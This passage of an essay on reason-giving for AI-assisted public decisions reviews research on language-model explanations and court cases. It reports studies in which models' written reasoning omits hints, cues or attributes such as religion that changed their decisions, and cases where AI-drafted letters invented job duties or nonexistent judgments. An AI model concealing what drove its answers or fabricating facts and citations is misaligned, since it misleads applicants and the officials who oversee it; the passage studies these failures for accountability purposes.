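Counterfactuals do distinguish the two fraud systems. Where both facts are needed for a flag, the claimant learns that removing the deposit alone would have prevented it. Where either fact is enough, the claimant learns that both would have had to be removed. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) also describes "semi-factual" explanations, which identify facts that could have been different without changing the result. A claimant in the second system could be told, "We would have flagged you even without the deposit."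 An explicit rule, such as "deposit or shared address", conveys all of this, and some methods can derive an approximate rule from a model's inputs and outputs.

Benefit rules often require an applicant to meet every condition, so failing any one of them leads to refusal. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested how a language model explains such refusals. In one case, a family applying for American public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact ruled them out. The model accurately cited the assets and the relevant regulation, but not the home. If the family spent down their assets and applied again, the authority would still refuse them because of the home.

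The study covered 20 language models and seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, public housing and student aid. Each model received the rules, the application and the refusal, and had to explain the refusal. Arunkumar calculated whether any change to the facts cited in the explanation could reverse the decision. In refusals with several reasons, the strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed this test 92 to 99 per cent of the time. Small open models, which anyone can download and run, passed 23 to 70 per cent of the time. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the strongest group averaged only 84 per cent.

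An explanation passes this generous test if some change to the facts it cites would work, even if it doesn't mention that change. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, the changes they proposed would have worked in only 8 to 56 per cent of explanations. The models also needed to see the rules. Without them, the pass rate of one good open model on the generous test fell from 97 to 58 per cent.

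Checking whether each stated reason is true does not catch this failure. Arunkumar had language models grade the explanations for correctness, and they gave 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations a four or five out of five. These grades barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. The best grader distinguished them almost perfectly when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Asking the models that wrote the explanations to name every rule that caused the refusal raised the pass rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the open models with the most room to improve.

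A human caseworker who stops at the first failed condition creates the same problem, but checking the rest takes a caseworker time. Fixed-rule software can check every condition in almost no extra time, so an authority that uses it has little excuse for a letter that names only one of three grounds.

### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They generate this text a word or so at a time, and each word depends on the earlier ones, so the reasoning can influence the answer, as written reasons did for the judges in Liu's motorcycle case. But the text need not include everything that influenced the answer.

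Researchers test for omissions by adding a known influence and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark suggesting that a particular answer was right. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't necessarily a complete one.

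Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended more on how developers trained a model than on its size. The exact figures are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Another of Young's results matters more for applicants such as Parent A, who would receive the final answer. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. An authority that keeps the letter but not the reasoning may therefore be discarding the more faithful of the two.

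In a public office, a sign of what somebody wants is more likely to appear in a document than in a question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 open models on 5,100 samples containing such a sign. The sign was explicit or implied, and appeared in either the user's message or material the model retrieved with a tool. All 15 models were more likely to follow the sign without mentioning it when it came through a tool, and this was usually also true when the sign was implied rather than explicit. These results suggest that if a model looks up Parent A's file and finds a manager's note about the tight budget, the note could affect the draft without appearing in the reasoning.

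Planted hints are artificial, and a model can follow one without reasoning at length. Written reasoning is probably more faithful when the task can't be done without it, such as adding up a year of fortnightly wages. A model can decide whether two night attacks make an illness "serious" without writing anything down, so that task may be more like following a hint than adding up wages.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for omissions in more realistic decisions. They had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions, with 1,336 to 2,500 files per task. Software produced two versions of a file that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's sex or the formality of the writing. The researchers reported an attribute if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and was cited in the reasoning in at most 30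 per cent of the pairs where the decisions differed.

In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 received the same loan application with different sentences about the applicant's religion. It rejected one version and approved the other. In its reasoning, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem when rejecting the application, and as acceptable given the applicant's creditworthiness when approving it. It did not cite religion in either case. Across 2,500 applications, members of minority religions had an approval rate 3.7 percentage points higher, but the model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4 per cent of the pairs in which the decision changed. Liu and Li found that Chinese judges similarly adjusted their reading of the facts to suit an outcome.

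Most of the hidden effects were between two and six points. In the loan task, two models favoured applications in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 points. An effect of that size would leave most decisions unchanged, but in a benefits office it would favour parents who write formally, and nobody could detect it from a single letter. The researchers caution that some unmentioned factors may be legitimate, and that software-generated edits sometimes change more than the intended attribute.

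Other evidence is more favourable to written explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models acted as observers and predicted each model's answer to a slightly different question, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer. The explanations reduced the observers' errors by 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanation helped more than another model's explanation of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

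But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five observers. In a dilemma about a car that must hit either four men or four women, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue into the men, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve the car into the men.

These findings are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues, because an explanation can describe a model's main criteria well enough to predict most results and still omit a factor that changes the result in a few close cases. Such an explanation may be good enough for judging whether the model generally applies the right test, but it does not help an applicant who suspects that their case was one of those few. The models tested are also older than those an authority could buy in late 2026. The strongest current models did well in Arunkumar's study, but they were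 explaining known rules, so the study does not show whether they would report what influenced their own decisions.

Looking inside the model does not yet solve the problem. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system a conversation with another model and asked whether a specific edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. Three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features did not improve the AI system's predictions. The tools usually detected both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but one of them linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

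### Checking an explanation against the law

A faithful account of how a model reached a decision may still not justify that decision. Górski reports that lawyers shown the output of common explanation tools, such as a text with the influential passages marked, were unsure what to make of it. Highlighted words do not give lawyers the facts, evidence and chains of argument they work with.

Prajescu and Confalonieri favour systems that build arguments for both sides and then apply a rule about which prevails. For Parent A, one argument would be that night attacks keep the parent from working, and the other that daily medicine controls the asthma. The municipality would then have to state why good control outweighs two attacks a year, the step Parent A is most likely to dispute. Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that such systems still need testing in courts. If a neural network has already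 decided, arguments that another program adds afterwards are no more faithful to how it decided than other after-the-fact reasons.

Software can also check the letter itself. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a checker built for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model translated the eligibility regulations and each explanation into logical rules. A solver, a program that tests whether statements can all be true together, then compared the regulations, the explanation, the facts and the outcome. If they conflicted, it listed the provisions involved.

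In the worked case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He had $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. The checker used a limit of $2,082 and found the explanation consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the explanation, the checker reported a conflict and identified the income rule.

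Across 50 cases from appeal records, each in its original form and with the outcome reversed, the checker classified about 98 per cent correctly. It was less precise at identifying the provision at fault, especially in income cases. Reversing the outcome is a crude test because it creates errors that few authorities make, such as refusing somebody for having too little income. The errors in real letters are subtler, such as an overlooked exception or a misread document.

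The San Diego case also shows that a consistent explanation may convey little. At his hearing, the man said he had been told that his unemployment benefits would not count as income. They did count, but the sentence that passed the check did not mention them. A caseworker following *Porter* would have had to address his point about the benefits once he raised it. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla accept that formal rules cannot fully capture vague standards and discretion, so their checker would help more in a dispute about the age limit in section 87 than in one about the meaning of "serious".

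The checker works the same way whether a caseworker, a fixed rule or a neural network made the decision. An authority could therefore run every letter through the checker before sending it, and hold human and machine letters to the same legal test.

### Running the same file again

The most direct way to find out whether a fact influenced a model is to change it and run the file again. An auditor could replace only Parent A's postcode and compare the results. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, two runs are enough. A language model's output usually varies from run to run, so the auditor needs many. Karvonen and colleagues ran each version of a prompt 30 times to find out why a model misread a piece of code. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 runs when the code used the names "max" and "min", and in only one of 30 when it used "a" and "b". A full investigation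 with several such edits cost about one or two dollars.

A caseworker given the same file again with a detail changed would remember the first version, and a colleague who reads the altered file instead may have a different threshold. Experiments on officials show what influences them on average, but not what decided Parent A's case. With a machine, an auditor can find out what decided an individual case by running the altered file through it, without relying on the machine's own explanation.

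Changing one fact at a time can miss facts that matter. In the fraud system where either fact is enough to trigger a flag, removing only the deposit or only the shared address changes nothing. An auditor who stopped there would conclude that neither fact mattered, although together they fully explain the flag. The auditor would have to change both to find this out. With ten facts there are ten single changes, 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all, so a thorough auditor needs some idea of where to look.

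Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes giving people who receive an adverse decision the right to run such tests. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their own file and see how the assessment changed, without access to the model's code. In Stewart's example, a hiring system scores a 58-year-old woman 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and the employer then has to justify the difference. This differs from a counterfactual explanation because the applicant chooses which facts to change, and can test those the organisation would prefer not to mention. Fifty runs would not quite be enough to change each of ten facts alone and in every pair, but they would cover most suspicions a person is likely to have.

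Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes about algorithms. In the disputes that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it succeeded in one of 11. Lawyers tend to take on strong cases and to obtain evidence in them, so access may not have caused the difference, as Stewart acknowledges. People with access succeeded at about the same rate whether the organisation had explained its decision in detail or not at all.

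Reruns work only if the authority has kept what it needs. Stewart would require organisations to test the version of the model that made the decision and to keep logs for three years. Rerunning a language model also requires the same instructions and retrieved documents. If the supplier has replaced the model since the refusal, a new run shows how the replacement treats Parent A, which may be quite different from how the original did. The altered file also has to be realistic. Adding ten nights in hospital without a diagnosis or discharge letter creates a file unlike any real one, and the model's response may reveal little.

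When a rerun exposes a fault, correcting it can affect many more cases than correcting an official's decision would. Caputo notes that a change to an algorithm carries over to every case it handles, while correcting one biased adjudicator's decision on appeal may not improve even that person's later decisions. But somebody still has to judge whether the fact that changed the result should have mattered. If more night attacks would have changed Parent A's result, the model may have been applying the Act properly, whereas a different postcode should have made no difference. If a caseworker made the final decision after reading the model's recommendation, the rerun tests only the recommendation, and the caseworker might have refused the claim anyway.

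## What are reasons worth when AI drafts them and an official signs?

When a caseworker makes the final decision with a model's help, the refusal Parent A receives carries the caseworker's name and reads like the caseworker's own reasoning. But the model may have produced a score, summarized the hospital file or written the whole refusal.

It matters which of these the system supplied, because a caseworker can compare a score with the file but tends to read a summary instead of the file. If the summary omits the night attacks, the caseworker may honestly report everything they considered, and the refusal will still rest on a mistake that nobody in the office has noticed. If the system writes the letter, the caseworker may never have held the reasons it states.

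### Summaries and drafts in use

Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to speed up unemployment benefit appeals with a Google AI service. The system would use the hearing transcript and documents to recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and would supply its own analysis. The referee, the official who decides the appeal, would sign the ruling or revise it. The department expected this to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale still described this as a plan in November 2025.

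If the five minutes include the referee's review, they leave no time to check the draft against the evidence. An hour of testimony is roughly 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read. Rejecting the draft also takes more work than accepting it, because the referee has to revise it and the department then investigates the discrepancy. A claimant may be unable to overturn the result, because a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's, according to experts cited by Pasquale.

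The UK Home Office tested AI summaries of asylum interviews in 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes a case. The Home Office removed 9 per cent of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. People look for such errors in a pilot, but in ordinary casework an official would find many of them only by reading the transcript, which is the work the tool is supposed to save.

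Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has given a confusing account of how it uses generative AI. A briefing for its minister, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), rules out generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications", but also lists summaries among the department's uses of generative AI and describes an internal chatbot, launched in early 2026, that helps staff with writing and analysis. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* may explain the apparent contradiction, because it classifies creating summaries and producing documents as administrative tasks outside the decision-making process.

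That classification looks doubtful after the case of Kémy Adé, an immunology researcher at McMaster University whom IRCC refused permanent residence in February 2026. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that IRCC refused her because her job duties did not match the experience she claimed. The duties in the letter included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never done or claimed to do. A disclaimer said that IRCC had used generative AI and that an officer had verified the generated content. It also said that AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to a Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. IRCC reopened the file at her lawyer's request.

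The last part of the disclaimer could have been true. An officer who believed that Adé built robot panels would have refused her even without a machine's recommendation. But the false description determined the outcome, so for Adé's purposes, whatever produced that description was part of the decision.

IRCC has also begun to disclose more of its officers' reasoning. Under the policy in its *Explaining application refusals* (2025), IRCC has sent the deciding officer's notes with most refusals of temporary residence since 29 July 2025, and with most refusals of permanent residence since 26 May 2026, which was too late for Adé's first refusal. The policy excludes humanitarian applications, and IRCC may remove sensitive passages from the notes. IRCC therefore tells people who go to court to say that they have not received the reasons, so that the court can request the full version.

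The notes should help applicants whose letters contain only standard phrases, but they may not show where the officer got the information. Immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari says in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that the records applicants can obtain have no simple notation showing whether automated sorting played a role. If an officer copies an error from a summary into the notes, the applicant can see the error, but it will look like the officer's own.

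### Decisions that cited judgments nobody could find

Adé could spot the mistake because she knew her own job, and a lawyer can spot an invented judgment by looking it up. In 2025 and 2026, several courts dealt with official decisions that relied on invented judgments. The courts differed in how far they established that AI was responsible.

The use of AI was not at issue in *Horvath v. Canada*, decided on 3 November 2026. The Refugee Protection Division, a tribunal, had removed a man's refugee status in 2024 because of a conviction in Hungary for harassing his former partner. The case turned partly on whether harassment is a "serious" crime under the Refugee Convention. The tribunal quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had consistently held that it is. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that Justice Grant could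 not find the quotation anywhere in the court's rulings and thought it "completely unclear" how it came to exist. He would have overlooked a missing reference to a real judgment, but this quotation appeared to settle a pivotal question. Because of this and other errors, he sent the case back.

The man's own lawyer told Mach that nobody had raised AI in the proceedings and that he did not believe the tribunal had used it. He blamed carelessness with the large volume of case law the government had supplied. The board that runs the tribunal said it directs its members not to use AI in their decisions. People can evidently produce phantom quotations too, so one false citation is weak evidence that a decision-maker used AI.

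In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India and Another* (2026), the judges of India's Supreme Court themselves checked the citations in an order by a customs officer in Surat. The officer had imposed a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on a man accused of declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown, and the High Court of Gujarat had dismissed the man's appeal in January 2026. Some of the cited judgments did not exist or had fake citations. Others were real but did not support the points the officer cited them for. The court said this appeared to be AI hallucination, and the government's lawyer did not contest the point. The court inferred the use of AI from the citations, without evidence of how the officer had drafted the order.

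The court set the penalty aside without considering whether the man had misdeclared the diamonds, and sent the case to a different officer of the same rank. It applied to a customs officer its earlier ruling that a judge's decision using fake AI-generated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the precedents affected the outcome.

In the Bombay High Court, Quanta Logistics argued that Mumbai's customs commissioner had used AI to write an order against it, without independent thought, and that two Supreme Court judgments cited in the order did not exist. The company had asked for copies of the two judgments in September and never received them. Joshi's *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* reports that the department agreed to have the order quashed and to reconsider the matter. Contestability's *A reason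 anyone can check is easy to contest* points out that the court's order of 30 October 2026 does not record that the judges checked the citations or that the department admitted using AI.

Two other Indian cases concerned tax. According to the Indian legal news service Bar and Bench, the tax authority's lawyer in *KMG Wires* (2025) conceded that three precedents cited in an assessment could not be found. The officer had also recorded that a supplier never replied to an inquiry, although it had. In August 2026 the Gujarat High Court quashed an order by a state tax officer in Surat who had relied on AI-generated judgments. LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) reports that the court demanded strict verification and human oversight and warned of contempt proceedings.

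| Case | Was AI use established? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *KMG Wires*, Bombay | Authority admitted only that nobody could find the judgments | Assessment set aside |
| Tax order, Gujarat | Court treated the judgments as AI-generated | Order quashed |
| *Gadiya*, Supreme Court of India | Court inferred it from the citations | Penalty set aside, different officer to decide |
| *Quanta Logistics*, Bombay | Alleged, with no finding | Order quashed by consent |
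| *Horvath*, Canada | Nobody argued it | Case sent back |

The Indian Supreme Court's rule is stricter than the Canadian approach in *Horvath*, where the judge asked whether the false quotation mattered. A strict rule can waste effort when the remaining reasons are sound. But it makes some sense if a fake citation suggests that nobody read the draft, because then the true citations deserve little trust either. The Canadian approach is better suited to occasional human error.

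Neither approach offers much protection against a careful-looking draft. If an authority had software check every citation against a database before a letter went out, that would remove the fake judgments, but an official could still sign drafts without reading them.

### Does deciding include a duty to think?

Quanta complained about the two missing judgments and also argued that the commissioner had not applied an independent mind. Pasquale similarly argues that, for most decisions, thinking about the case is part of the official's job, and the official cannot delegate it to a machine or anybody else.

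The best authority for this is an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). A minister had to consider representations people had sent in about an Aboriginal heritage site threatened by a bridge. Some contained secrets that women were not supposed to share with men, and he relied on a summary instead of reading them. The Federal Court held that this was not enough. Justice Burchett accepted that staff could help the minister learn what the documents contained, but the minister could not simply adopt somebody else's assessment of their worth. Justice Kiefel added that a minister who had only a summary of the representations would be considering "someone else's view of them".

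On that reasoning, an official who reads only an AI summary of Parent A's evidence has not considered the evidence. But the statute in that case required the minister to consider the representations personally, and the law doesn't impose the same duty on every caseworker. Pasquale also accepts that a minister need not read every page of a 700-page submission, only engage with the arguments that could decide the case. Pasquale accepts too that a computer may handle simple, low-stakes matters, such as a fishing licence, if there is a reasonable opportunity to appeal to a person.

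The obvious objection is that officials have always signed other people's drafts. Judges sign drafts by their clerks, and ministers sign drafts by their departments. Pasquale replies that a clerk understands something of the world and of what a refusal means to the person who receives it, whereas a language model only predicts text. This reply is not very strong, because a clerk with plenty of life experience may misread a file that a model reads correctly. Pasquale's better reply is that if the law requires the official to consider the case, the quality of the assistant is irrelevant, and even an excellent human clerk could not fulfil that duty for the official.

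The duty is hard to enforce. In the first *Morgan* case (1936), the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", although subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence. An official who signs an unread draft breaks this rule, but under the 1941 *Morgan* ruling, courts usually don't allow officials to be questioned about their thinking.

Canadian courts mostly avoid the question by judging the written reasons. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, review challenges to Chinook, the spreadsheet tool at issue in *Haghshenas*. In *Raja*, the applicant lost because he had no evidence that the tool had caused the officer to overlook anything. In *Safarian*, an officer's notes were largely stock phrases that appeared to come from Chinook. The judge set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical, but did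 not object to stock phrases in themselves. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan. The judge did not find that Chinook had caused this, but warned that giving an officer a truncated view of an application through such a tool could lead to an unreasonable decision.

*Mehrara* (2024) takes this approach furthest. The applicants wanted to see the officer's working notes and the software's risk indicators. The judge refused because an officer's thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to whether the reasons are adequate (quoted in Administrative Law Matters, *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*). The applicants still won because the officer had not answered their detailed evidence.

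These rulings deal well with bad drafts, whether a person or a machine wrote them, but good drafts are harder. A language model can answer every point in Parent A's application, and the resulting letter might satisfy a Canadian judge even if the official had spent ten seconds on it. In Britain and Australia, a claimant could instead argue that the official had fettered their discretion by following the tool automatically, but would still need evidence of what the official did. Yee-Fui Ng, whose book Pasquale discusses, notes that American law has no equivalent doctrine.

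### Must an authority check the tool?

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) starts from a different duty in English law. Huq argues that the common law requires an authority to find out whether a tool that assists its officials without replacing them is suitable and reliable. This duty does not require a court to work out what anyone was thinking. Oliver Butler calls such tools "augmented decision-making systems". The authority remains legally responsible for decisions made with them, but Article 22C does not cover those decisions if the official's involvement is meaningful.

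The argument rests on *Tameside*, a 1976 House of Lords case. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He thought the council could not select pupils in time because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and then taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The Lords ruled against him because he had never established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers.

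An official who relies on an AI recommendation without knowing whether the tool works is in a similar position. Suppose Parent A lived in England and the council used a tool to summarise medical files. Before relying on it, the council should find out how often its summaries omit a symptom, and whether anybody has tested it on children's records or only on adults'. A single caseworker could not check this for each claim. The council would have to do it once, repeat it when the supplier changed the model, and tell its caseworkers what it found.

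The *Tameside* duty is weaker than this may suggest, as Huq acknowledges. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court explained that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to inquire. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. A council that had tested its tool once on a modest sample would probably satisfy the duty, but one that had bought it on the basis of a brochure might not.

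Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on English administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review when fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is strict enough, because the more heavily an authority relies on a tool, the more a rational decision depends on the tool's reliability. The duty therefore becomes more demanding without a new test. Judges could adopt Huq's approach more easily than Craig's, but claimants would have to show heavy reliance, which a letter written in an official's voice tends to conceal.

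Discrimination law may offer a stronger argument. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of the software secret, but the police could not delegate their statutory equality duty to it. A parent who suspected that a summarising tool worked less well on files in poor English might rely on the same duty if this affected some ethnic groups more than others.

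### Do officials follow the advice?

These legal arguments matter most if officials accept whatever the system proposes. The experiments suggest something more complicated.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with 605 and 904 people and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received advice from an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. In all three experiments, they were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, though they may have deferred too much to both.

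In the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept advice when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias, in which case the effect may not last.

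In *"Just like I thought"* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers selectively trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement. Adding an explanation did not increase their trust.

Officials can also catch errors in real work. When a county in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score for reports of child neglect, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about each family to compare with the score, whereas an official who has only an AI summary has nothing to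 check it against.

All of these studies used scores or short recommendations, but a language model can also supply an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and it shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The participants were members of the public writing about a general question, but a caseworker who edits a draft refusal may be open to the same influence.

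Kyra Wilson and colleagues found even stronger effects in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people screened job applicants with a simulated AI system. Without its advice, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they also favoured that group, up to 90 per cent of the time.

The police officers and the people screening applicants may have behaved differently because the officers already had a view. People seem to resist advice when it contradicts a firm opinion they hold, and to accept it when they have no firm opinion. If this holds for casework, a draft would have little influence on a caseworker who found Parent A's claim clear, and a lot on one who was undecided. Drafts would also do little to make strict and generous caseworkers decide more alike, because each would accept the drafts that suited them. Nobody appears to have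 tested this on officials who use language models to write real refusals.

### A first view, a log and an attached summary

One proposed remedy is for officials to record their own view before they see the draft. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar measures on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Taken together, the measures reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so staff given a choice would probably not use them.

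Committing to a view first can also make people less open to correct advice from AI. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. This resembles the stubbornness that Tetlock and colleagues expected of people who have already taken a position. A caseworker might avoid some of it by noting the main points for and against the claim instead of a verdict. Writing something down first also keeps the deciding and the writing together, which matters because Liu found that delegating the writing reinforced judges' bias. But it achieves little if the caseworker's first view comes from an AI summary.

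Another remedy is to keep a log of what the system produced, what the official opened and what they changed. In *Mehrara*, the judge cautioned that systematically deleting material generated by processing software may not be best practice, especially where it includes risk indicators. A log would also avoid the *Morgan* problem, because a court could use it to learn whether an official had opened the hospital file and would not have to ask what the official was thinking.

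Logs are easy to misread. An immigration lawyer told Daily Hive that the reasons for a refusal had the same timestamp as the processing of the application, which made him doubt that anybody had reviewed it. His doubt is reasonable, but if the software uploads the decision and the reasons together, the timestamps would match even if an official had spent an hour carefully reviewing the application. An official may also leave a draft unedited because it was right. And once officials know that managers count edits, they can change a few words in each letter without reviewing it.

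An authority would learn more by testing its officials. It could plant errors, such as an invented hospital visit, in a small number of drafts and stop those letters before they went out. Suppose officials caught 30 of 50 planted errors, and 9 per cent of ordinary drafts contained a similar error. If officials also missed two in five of the ordinary errors, about 36 letters in every 1,000 would go out with a mistake. Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha's doubts about audits of thoughtfulness, including that they cost money and that those with the power to impose them may not want them. Planting errors at least avoids another difficulty Samaha raises, which is defining and proving rubber-stamping.

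Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but a general disclaimer achieves little. Adé's letter said that AI had been involved and that an officer had checked the output, but it did not say which sentences came from the system. If an authority adds the same disclaimer to every letter, people will soon learn nothing from it.

The municipality could instead attach the AI summary. Parent A knows how many night attacks there have been and would notice if the summary left them out. Sending the summary before deciding would be better still. Section 19 of the Danish Public Administration Act already requires authorities to let people comment on certain unfavourable information before a decision, and the same letter could include any summary the caseworker intends to rely on. This would catch mistakes about the child more reliably than mistakes about the law, which Parent A is no better placed to detect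 than the caseworker who signed the draft.

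## How do people who receive decisions respond to the reasons?

Parent A can catch a mistake in a refusal only if they read the letter, understand it and think an appeal is worth the effort. Researchers have mostly studied an earlier step, whether people find the reasons fair.

### Do reasons make a refusal seem fairer?

The largest experiment on this question comes from Germany. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) had 4,250 people read three invented refusal letters. The participants matched the German population aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and education. The first letter refused an Afghan asylum seeker a move from a reception centre in Cologne to one in Hamburg, where his sister lived. The second refused a mother a bilingual daycare place within walking distance of home. The third refused a business psychology graduate a place on a master's programme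 in psychology. After each letter, participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings.

They wrote five versions of each letter and gave each participant the same version in all three cases. About half the participants received letters signed by an official called Meyer. The others received unsigned letters stating that the decision was made completely automatically. The signed and unsigned letters gave identical reasons, so a difference in ratings shows how people reacted to the idea that a machine had decided.

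| Reasons in the letter | Daycare example | Human advantage, all cases | Human advantage, daycare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No place is available for your child | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Empty formula | We applied the applicable regulations | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity at the centres you chose | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Rule and counterfactual explanation | You could have had an offer if you had considered centres further away | 0.21 | 0.36 |
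| Rule and specific ground | The centres you chose have no free places | 0.17 | 0.26 |

Participants rated the human decisions as fairer with every version, but individualised reasons cut the difference by more than half. They raised the average rating from 3.2 with no reasons to about 4.0 for human decisions, and from 2.7 to about 3.8 for automated ones. An automated refusal with individualised reasons scored higher than a human refusal with no reasons or with only a general rule (3.6). German law exempts some automated notices from the duty to give reasons, although in this experiment individualised reasons improved the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human decisions.

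Henning and Langenbach conclude that individualised reasons effectively closed the gap in the refugee and university cases. This is convincing for the university case, where the remaining difference was less than a tenth of a point. In the refugee case, the difference was still about 0.2 points, roughly the same as across all three cases. A difference of that size in a single case could be due to chance, but the experiment does not show that the gap had closed there.

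Even the empty formula raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. In the university case, participants who thought a human had decided rated the formula as highly as the individualised reasons. The first refusal letter to Parent A, which offered only "an overall assessment of the case", would be inadequate in Denmark and under *Porter*, but it might have been rated quite highly in this experiment. An authority that judged its letters by such ratings could keep some unlawful ones.

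The two kinds of individualised reasons scored about the same overall, but in the daycare case the specific ground scored about 0.4 points higher than the counterfactual explanation. The mother had asked for daycare near home, so telling her she should have looked further away may have sounded like a reproach.

All three cases involved fairly clear criteria, such as a minimum number of credits in biological psychology. Henning and Langenbach caution that the results may differ when a decision requires discretion. A parent who disagrees about the meaning of "serious" might be harder to satisfy than a student who is two credits short.

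### Why does a human decision seem easier to understand?

In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner argued that people believe they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones, even when they know equally little about both. This illusion arises partly because people assume that another person decides much as they would, and are less inclined to assume this about a program.

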